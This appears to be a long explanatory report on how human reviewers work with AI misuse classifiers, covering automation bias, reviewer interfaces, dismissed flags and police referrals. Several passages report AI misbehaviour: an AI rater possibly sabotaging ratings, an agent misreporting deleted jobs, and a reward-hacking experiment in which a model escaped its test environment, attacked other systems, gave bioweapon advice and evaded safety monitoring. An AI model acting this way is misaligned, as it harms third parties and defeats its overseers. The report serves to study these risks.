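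In the same experiment, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This weakens the case for having two reviewers approve every police report. In the earlier example, two reviewers who each wrongly report 10% of harmless users would together report only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a misleading recommendation that sways them both, the figure is about 5.3%.

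### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

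| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the suggestions did not come from a real AI system.

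Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested a tool that marks suspected bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of harmless scans as unremarkable without the tool, but only 23% when the tool had wrongly marked something on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially given the mammogram results.

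Wrong advice from AI also misled doctors who had been trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model now well behind the best. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians with unaltered advice. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop averaged about 28 points on those cases.

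The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants used it. The trial does not show how the physicians would have done without AI, or how they would respond to the subtler mistakes a model makes on its own.

Rates of harm are lower in the newest experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. A judgement counted as correct if it put the share on the right side of 25%. In 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times (about 7%), while right advice corrected a mistaken one only 29 times. Time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

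*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found even less. Accuracy fell in 32 of 5,264 readings with AI assistance (0.6%), and a pathologist had clearly adopted a wrong answer from the model in only 12 of those 32. The 0.6% is low mostly because the model was rarely wrong. It was wrong in just 120 readings, and pathologists adopted its mistake in one in ten of those.

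Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with cited sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had started out right and the model was wrong, and the physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). They used some judgment, since always deferring to the model would have meant giving up the right answer in all 48. The tool used Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025.

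Better models will give wrong advice less often, which lowers the total harm but may not lower the share of mistakes that people accept. When a tool is wrong one time in 50, its mistakes are rare enough for the prevalence effect to apply. The remaining mistakes may also be more plausible than those of a weaker tool.

### Whether the person adds anything

People who use a good AI tool usually do better than people who don't. But a company deciding whether to pay for a review often needs to know whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for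 small samples.

The human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

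Misuse review is mostly a choice between fixed options, which puts it among the tasks where human-AI pairs did worse. One set of experiments in the collection shows how much the outcome also depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. The experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate each time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to overrule it.

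Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the work for generative AI, on almost entirely different studies. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Still, two such different collections of studies are unlikely to agree on the direction by chance.

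Clinical research has found similar results. A 2025 review of 52 studies, quoted by Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

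### Fewer people, or a different task for them

On the most obvious reading of these results, companies should take people out of the decisions that software makes better. If a classifier working alone would judge 73% of some type of case correctly, and a reviewer with its advice would judge 69% correctly, the company is paying for reviews that make its decisions less accurate. Keeping the reviewer as a formality would also mislead users and regulators, who will believe that someone checked.

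To act on this, the company has to know that its software is better, and accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. With one harmful conversation in 100,000, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. The pooled experiments mostly used measures such as accuracy, error and quality, but a company has to weigh a missed shooting against a wrongly suspended account. It also needs correct answers for a sample of live cases, and people usually have to supply them.

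The argument is weaker still when someone is trying to evade detection. *Human-AI Complementarity* says that AI raters may have weaknesses that people don't share, so a team of both could be harder to exploit than either alone. The paper also warns that a more capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. When the suspect is an AI model, a company that removes human reviewers is relying on one model to report another.

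Alternatively, the experiments may have tested a bad way for people and AI to work together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 collection, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those pairs beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22, but with so few results this could be chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the experiments that divided it may also have differed in other ways.

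The two readings are compatible, and Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment used both. The AI was 87.7% accurate across all 1,918 sentences but 60.5% accurate on the 280 it left to people, where a majority vote of people reached 71.3%. In the meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did well when people were more accurate than the AI, as they were on this set. The researchers then changed what these people saw.

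### Do explanations help?

A common remedy for automation bias is to have the AI explain its answers so that people can spot faulty reasoning. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, raises the concern that a rater who sees a persuasive explanation with the AI's answer might always defer to that answer.

The fact-checking experiment supports the concern. One group saw only the AI's search results and word-for-word quotes from web pages. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Other groups, who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, scored about 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Their gains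 and losses roughly cancelled out, and only the display limited to searches and quotes clearly improved overall accuracy.

By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes no longer helped them, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that helps new reviewers may therefore make the same people less accurate some months later.

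Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on a task much closer to misuse review. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and chose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single law recommended by an AI, with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. A third group had no help.

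When the AI was wrong, 46% of people with the single recommendation chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on each side. The researchers had made the arguments for the wrong law stronger, so the second group also had to resist misleading text. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the single recommendation works better only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People with the single recommendation also decided faster, with a median of 204 seconds per decision compared with 236.

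The most damaging mistakes were near misses, where the AI recommended a law close to the correct one. People found it much easier to reject an irrelevant law. For a misuse reviewer, a near miss might be a security researcher's message that the classifier has labelled as an attack. The wording fits both research and an attack, so a confident rationale can easily lead the reviewer to the wrong conclusion.

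Evidence can also mislead reviewers when they see it alongside the model's conclusion. In the dermatology experiment, physicians judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a citation supported the model's answer. This may explain why DeepMind's quotes did no harm. Its raters saw the quotes without the AI's conclusion, so they had to decide what the quotes showed. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and cases with a convincing citation may have been harder.

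The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing an explanation or the AI's confidence. The 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but explanations could produce those gains by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right, without making them better at catching its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. Sharma's fraud agent would also be a poor aid to reviewers, because it gave coherent rationales for its mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

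An explanation is most useful to a reviewer when it points to something the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can check "The user asked for the building's floor plan in message 14 and the guard's hours in message 31" by reading those two messages, but "The conversation shows escalating hostile intent" gives them only a conclusion to accept or reject.

### What the reviewer's screen shows

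A misuse reviewer may see a risk score, a highlighted passage, a machine-written summary and a recommended action. No AI company has published an experiment on how these affect its own reviewers, so the effects have to be inferred from research on other tasks.

The classifier's score is useful for deciding which case to review next, but the argument for showing it to the reviewer is weak. In DeepMind's experiment, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence level. A reviewer who sees the score may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a score of 80% because of one violent sentence. The reviewer reads the sentence, finds it alarming, and takes the 80% as a second reason for concern, even though the score is based only on that sentence. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a judgement keeps that judgement at least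 partly independent of the classifier.

A highlighted passage resembles the quotes that helped DeepMind's raters. It saves time and lets the reviewer read the user's own words, but unmarked text can begin to look safe. A monitor might highlight a rude message that an agent sent early in a long log and leave unmarked the file that it uploaded to an outside server an hour later. A reviewer who judges only the highlight will close the case as trivial. This omission error occurs inside a flagged case, but it resembles the one the students made when the aid gave no warning and the gauge was in the red. The reviewer also needs to see the text around the passage, since an apparent threat may follow a request to "write the villain's next speech".

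Summaries pose a more serious problem because they replace the evidence. A language model that has misread a log will tend to write a summary that fits its misreading. For example, an engineer might tell an agent early on to use the team's shared password if a job gets stuck. Two hundred steps later, the job gets stuck and the agent does so. A monitor that misses the permission may write "agent used a credential it had not been given in order to restart a job". This summary is clear and alarming, and the reader cannot tell from it that the engineer had given permission.

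A summary can also err in the other direction. If an agent deletes other people's jobs and writes that it is removing its own, the summary may repeat that account as fact. Experts reading such material can make the same mistake, as happened in Anthropic's first analysis of Claude's intrusions, which relied on what the model had written about a simulation.

Summaries that omit key evidence could leave many errors uncorrected. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 100 logs, and a reviewer who read every log in full would notice 80 of the mistakes. If the summary omits the deciding line in 40 of the logs, and the reviewer opens only a quarter of those, the reviewer would notice only 56. Reading the summaries more carefully would not recover the other 24. The company could recover some of them by having the summary cite the exact lines behind each statement, and by requiring the reviewer to open the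 log before any serious action. It could also have the summariser search for evidence against the flag, such as a user's permission or signs of fiction. The experiment on illegal posts gives some reason to expect that this search would help.

A recommended action has most of the weaknesses of a single recommended law. If the screen offers "suspend account" as the preselected choice, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and the reviewer may have to justify it. Showing the arguments for and against may not fix this. When the AI in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of people who saw those arguments chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single recommendation, though the difference could be chance. Getting the category right did not make people more measured about the penalty, so a company probably has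 to ask for the two decisions separately.

### Misses that reviewers cannot see

The students in the simulator could have caught every event the aid failed to report, because they could see the gauges and the map. A reviewer whose queue contains only flagged cases cannot see the conversations the classifier missed, so neither training nor a better screen can help them catch a harmful one.

Experience in the queue may even give reviewers the wrong impression of the classifier. In the earlier example, a reviewer working through the filtered queue will find that 85% of the flags are false alarms and will never see any of the 24 harmful conversations that the classifier or the filter let through. The natural conclusion is that the system is oversensitive. If managers then ask whether the threshold can safely be raised, reviewers will probably say yes, based on thousands of cases that contain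 no information about what the system misses.

The same error can occur higher up in the company, as it did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors. The people responsible could have noticed the gap only by checking something other than the flags, such as a daily count of the conversations the classifier scored, or a harmful test conversation the classifier should have flagged.

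## When reviewers dismiss a classifier that is right

Reviewers can also close a flag that was correct, which is a *wrongful dismissal*. Suppose a classifier flags a conversation in which a user really is planning to attack a former colleague. One reviewer, who has already closed 40 false alarms that morning, reads two lines and closes the flag. Another reads the whole conversation but mistakes it for a short story. A third sees that the plan is real and bans the user, but doesn't call the police because the company's rules require an imminent threat and the user hasn't mentioned a date.

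Nobody warns the colleague in any of these versions, but the causes differ. The hurried reviewer distrusted the classifier, and the patient one misjudged the evidence. The reviewer who banned the user agreed with the classifier but followed a policy that sets a high bar for calling the police. Retraining that reviewer would not get the colleague warned, and neither would lowering the bar in the other two cases.

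A company's records may not separate these causes. In its April 2026 account of how it handles violence, OpenAI said reviewers can dismiss a flag or "deprioritize" it as low risk. A closed flag could therefore mean that the reviewer thought the classifier was wrong, or only that other cases seemed more pressing.

### How false alarms affect trust

False alarms can lead people to ignore true alarms or respond to them late, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), people busy with another task received alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most people's response rates roughly matched the share that were genuine. If reviewers did the same with the filtered queue in the earlier example, where 15% of the flags are correct, they would read only about 15% of the cases properly. Unless they could spot the harmful cases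 at a glance, they would close about 65 of the 76 without reading them properly.

That would be a bad policy, because at the costs assumed earlier the average flag in that queue is well worth reviewing. Without the second-stage filter, the average flag would not be worth reviewing, so some distrust of a classifier that looks for rare harms is warranted.

Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms harmed their overall performance more than an aid prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

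Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found little sign of the effect among professionals at work. They examined 495 alerts from US air traffic control centres, each warning that two aircraft might pass too close together. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers were ignoring genuine alerts or responding more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

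Misuse reviewers fall somewhere between the students and the controllers. The controllers were already following the aircraft and could judge each alert against what they knew, while a reviewer knows nothing about a conversation until it is flagged. Reviewers also see a much higher share of false alarms, 85% in the filtered queue. But they can read the full text and usually have more time than a controller. The students' results are most relevant to reviewers with a long queue and a speed target, who have to divide their attention in a similar way.

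Security analysts are a closer comparison. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that false positives were very common but attributed most of them to *benign triggers*, where the tool correctly detects an activity that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network for weaknesses. The study collected analysts' views of their alarms and did not measure how many real attacks they dismiss.

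Benign triggers matter in misuse review because the classifier's description of the text is accurate. If the classifier flags working ransomware code that a lecturer wrote for a security course, the reviewer closes the case because of who the user is. After 50 such cases, the reviewer may believe the next user who claims to be a lecturer without checking, and an attacker can easily make that claim.

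No AI company has measured how much reviewers' distrust of a classifier affects their work. The best sign of the problem in similar work is a moderator's account to Bloomberg that colleagues no longer looked at a tool's suggestions. Measuring the effect would be difficult because harm is rarer in a queue with more false alarms, and rarity alone would make reviewers miss more of it (the prevalence effect). To separate the two causes, a company could mix known harmful cases into the queue and label some as classifier flags and others as reports from a trusted partner. Reviewers who distrust the classifier would miss more of the cases labelled as its flags, while rarity alone would make them miss both kinds equally often.

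### Dismissed flags in Anthropic's training

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on its training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These environments were automated tasks that Anthropic had frozen for repair in April.

Anthropic did not say how many flags reviewers dismissed or why. Time pressure is a plausible cause, given the backlog that spring, and so is distrust of the flags. Anthropic said it expected to work more closely with the staff responsible for the environments to make its flags more precise, which suggests that false alarms were a problem.

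Wrongly clearing a flawed training environment can do more harm than most reviewing mistakes in misuse cases, such as leaving one fraudster active, because the environment can change how a model behaves with all its users. To see how bad the effect could be, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

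The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment therefore shows the behavior the flags were meant to prevent, but not what dismissing them actually caused, because it concentrated 80 known bad environments in a single model's training. Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that remaining flaws in its training contributed to Claude's intrusions into real systems.

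### The restored account in Doe v. OpenAI

A lawsuit against OpenAI describes what may have been a reviewer's misjudgement. The law firm Edelson PC filed the complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), in San Francisco in April, and it presents only the plaintiff's side. She says that a former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and managers.

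According to the complaint, OpenAI told the man on August 28, 2025 that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal that day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day it restored his access and told him it had closed the account by mistake.

The complaint alleges that a human member of OpenAI's safety team made the final decision. The emails it quotes don't prove this, since the one restoring the account came from "The OpenAI team" and gave no reason. The complaint also alleges that when the employee looked at the account, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the plaintiff has not seen the man's chat logs. She knows the titles from a screenshot he sent nearly a month after OpenAI restored the account, so the conversations may not have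 existed at the time of the review. The second title may not refer to violence, because the man believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and one of his documents was about mothers' sleep apnea suffocating unborn babies.

Police arrested him in January 2026, and he was charged with communicating bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon. The plaintiff's lawyers argue that the arrest and charges confirmed the original flag. They are evidence that he was dangerous, but he may still never have asked for help with a mass-casualty weapon. A reviewer who checked only for weapons could have been right to reject the flag and still have missed the stalking.

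The complaint describes two later chances to catch the mistake. Within days of getting his account back, the man sent OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave the plaintiff's full name. The team allegedly treated his messages as a login problem. In November the plaintiff reported him herself. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. If these allegations are true, reading the original flag more accurately would not have been enough, because OpenAI's larger failure was that nobody connected the flag, the man's emails and the plaintiff's report.

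### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral. The reviewers therefore upheld the classifier's flag, and the dispute is about the threshold for calling the police and who decided that the case fell below it.

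Accounts of that decision differ, even when they draw on the same Wall Street Journal reporting. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) describes about a dozen employees who debated alerting the authorities and decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter does not describe any internal disagreement.

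No court has settled the matter. OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss dozens of lawsuits by victims and their families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's attorney general says the company has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, the public cannot judge whether the conversations met the old standard.

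The reviewers may have applied that standard correctly. An attack that comes eight months later is hard to call imminent, so the rule would tend to exclude someone whose plans develop slowly. In the letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI's criteria had since become more flexible and that the company would now refer the account. But OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it wrote this, and that knowledge makes the warning signs look clearer. A better test would mix the old conversations with those of other banned users and give them all to reviewers who don't know which user became violent. The test would also show how many harmless people the company would report to the police under the new criteria.

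The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company learned of a second account only after the shooter's name became public. Closing an account can make a case look resolved while the person continues elsewhere unnoticed.

### When to tell the police

Canada's government put pressure on OpenAI to report more. According to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's executives, and the justice minister threatened regulation if it did not change. Geist would rather companies be more open than send more reports to the police. In the United States, AI companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

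The case for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill many people, while most police enquiries end without lasting harm. The police can also check things that a reviewer cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. Most conversations don't contain enough evidence to prove that the user is planning an attack, so a company that waits for proof will usually not contact the police.

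Privacy is one objection. Writing in Futurism, Al-Sibai described an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that they will never act on, and some may stop if they expect a police visit. Research on therapy gives this worry some support. Edwards (2014) compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients became less candid or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The figure may not apply to chatbot users, who are in a different position, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings always save lives.

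Needless police contact can also do serious harm, particularly to someone in a mental health crisis. A case in Brazil shows how hard it can be to tell a successful referral from a mistaken one. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI informed Brazil's government, and the authorities held the man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if the messages were fiction or the replies changed their meaning, it led to the detention of an innocent man.

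In a post on October 30, 2026, OpenAI linked to a report of this case as evidence that its referrals were disrupting violent plans. It also disclosed there that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The Brazilian case was probably not one of them. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days, so he was arrested around June 20, before the quarter began.

OpenAI reportedly made only 15 to 30 referrals a year in earlier years. At 200 a quarter, it would make 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times as many. The earlier figure is less certain than the new one because OpenAI's post gives no number for any previous period, and the two figures may not count the same things. Neither includes OpenAI's far more numerous reports of child abuse images.

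The more flexible criteria probably explain part of the increase, but OpenAI may also have detected more threats or had more users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the post also omits the outcomes of the referrals and the number of accounts banned. Without those figures, readers can't work out what share of banned users OpenAI reports, or how often its referrals were right.

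We need those outcomes to judge the change. Suppose that under the old threshold a company made six referrals a quarter and three concerned real plans, while under the new one it makes 200 and 20 concern real plans. The company now finds 17 more real plans but also makes 177 more needless referrals, or about ten for each extra plan found. Many people would accept that if a needless referral meant a polite phone call, but fewer would if it often meant weeks in custody. If the new threshold found only one more real plan, 200 referrals would be much harder to defend.

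Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027. OpenAI is also adding measures less severe than a police report. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These measures let the company act on a worrying case below the referral threshold, but they don't warn a potential victim.

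### Reducing wrongful dismissals

Wrongful dismissals are much easier to study than the harm a classifier misses, because the company already has a list of the flags that reviewers closed. In the earlier example, 505 cases reach reviewers and 76 are harmful. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, they close about 394 cases, about eight of them harmful. That is one in 50, compared with one in 2 million of the conversations the classifier did not flag.

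The easiest remedy is to make reviewers give a reason when they close a flag. The reason should be something another person can check, such as "the user says in message 3 that this is a scene from a novel", rather than just "false positive". At a minute each, reasons for the 394 closed cases would add about six and a half hours to 42 hours of reviewing. Over time, they would also show why reviewers dismiss correct flags. Many vague reasons after very short readings would point to distrust or haste, while detailed but mistaken ones would point to misjudgement. However, if only dismissals need a reason, a tired reviewer can save time by agreeing with the classifier. Requiring a reason for every decision avoids this but takes longer.

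A second reader takes more time. Rereading all 394 closed cases would take about 33 hours. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, this catches about seven of the eight harmful cases but leads to wrongful action against another 39 harmless users. At the costs used earlier, the net benefit is still about 2,900 units. But if half of the harmful cases would mislead any reader, the benefit only about equals the cost. A company can make the second reader less likely to repeat the first reader's mistakes by hiding the first decision and providing different evidence, such as the user's other conversations. It can also limit second readings to the most serious kinds of flag.

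Adding reviewers will not change a decision that follows from the rules. If the reports about Tumbler Ridge are accurate, about a dozen people discussed that case. A company that changes its rules can go back to the cases it closed under the old ones. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year for possible referral to the police. Such a review could find people who are still dangerous, but it takes reviewers away from current cases, and some of the old conversations will describe a crisis that has passed.

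A company can also make serious flags harder to close. For example, it might require a senior investigator to review the whole account before closing a flag for mass-casualty weapons. If 20 of the 505 cases were this serious and each took an hour, the rule would add 20 hours, nearly half the time spent on all the other reviews. It would also keep innocent people locked out for longer. Another rule might send contradictory decisions to another reviewer. It would have applied to the sequence alleged in Doe, in which OpenAI upheld the ban and reversed it a day later, but it would also have made a chemistry teacher flagged by mistake wait longer.

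Anthropic has chosen a stricter rule for its training environments and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Some high-risk environments were still on hold for manual review in late August. Wrongly holding back a sound environment delays training and wastes engineers' time, but it doesn't harm customers.

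## Loss of skill when classifiers do most of the work

Asking a senior investigator to review every serious flag helps only if the investigator's judgement is still good. Classifiers could weaken that judgement by taking over the work that built it. *Skill decay* is the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice. For example, an investigator who found linked accounts by hand for years may no longer be able to do so after letting software group them for two years.

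A recruit who joined after the software arrived and never learned to link accounts has the same gap as an investigator who has forgotten how, but the recruit has not lost a skill. People usually regain a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it, so the investigator may need a refresher, while the recruit needs the whole course. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an experimenter who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. He and other early researchers relearned such skills more quickly than they had first learned them.

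Letting a skill fade is sometimes sensible. A team that uses hash-matching to recognise known abuse images and spends the time saved learning how a new kind of scam works is probably better off.

### What investigators need to practise

Automation affects some of the abilities investigators rely on more than others. AI companies have not published how much practice their investigators get, so the last column below is an inference from how the companies' systems work.

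| Ability | Example | Likely effect of automation on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an odd pattern | Noticing that staff of a "Hong Kong" consultancy write in mainland China's characters | Less practice, because software chooses what people read |
| Forming rival explanations | Asking whether an agent stole a password or had permission to use it | Less practice if a summary already explains the case |
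| Linking accounts | Following a hashtag from a ChatGPT conversation to accounts on X | Less practice if software groups the accounts |
| Judging intent | Deciding whether a ransom note is for a novel | Less practice on plain cases, but still plenty on doubtful ones |
| Knowing the harm area | Recognising the usual stages of a romance scam | Less practice on familiar schemes |

Spotting odd patterns may be the skill investigators are most likely to lose, because it depends on knowing what ordinary activity looks like. Someone who reads mainly the agent logs that a classifier ranks as most worrying could lose track of how often harmless agents behave strangely.

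### How fast trained skills fade

The best-known estimate of skill decay comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who pooled 189 results from 53 articles. According to Tatel, people had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (Tatel gives both figures). A fall that large would move an average performer to about the bottom tenth of the group's scores at the end of training. But the estimate for more than a year rests on only three results, and about half of all the results covered gaps of a week or less.

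Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 1.02 standard deviations and speed by only 0.33. If reviewing follows the same pattern, an out-of-practice reviewer could keep up the usual pace while making more mistakes, and a company that tracked only speed would not notice. Tatel doubts that the two measures are comparable, since people can trade one for the other.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's research, pooled 1,344 results. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training within about 6.5 months, and half the speed within about 13. These figures cover only skills with a physical component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube, so they are weak evidence of how quickly someone forgets how to investigate a fraud ring.

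*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* is more relevant because it includes mental work. Across 111 results, the average loss was a moderate 0.38 standard deviations. People lost the most skill on tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones, and the least on mainly physical tasks. This is a reason for concern because investigating misuse is almost entirely mental. However, the loss did not grow steadily with time away from the task, so a company can't use these results to work out how often its staff need practice.

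Most of this research is about people who stopped doing a task altogether. Airline pilots are a closer comparison, since they keep flying while automation does much of the work. In a 2014 experiment in a NASA flight simulator, researchers took away various aids from 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer.

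| Task without the usual aids | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned altitude on approach | 0 of 48 |
| Keeping to the assigned speed on approach | 3 of 48 |
| Keeping to the assigned speed after abandoning a landing | 12 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

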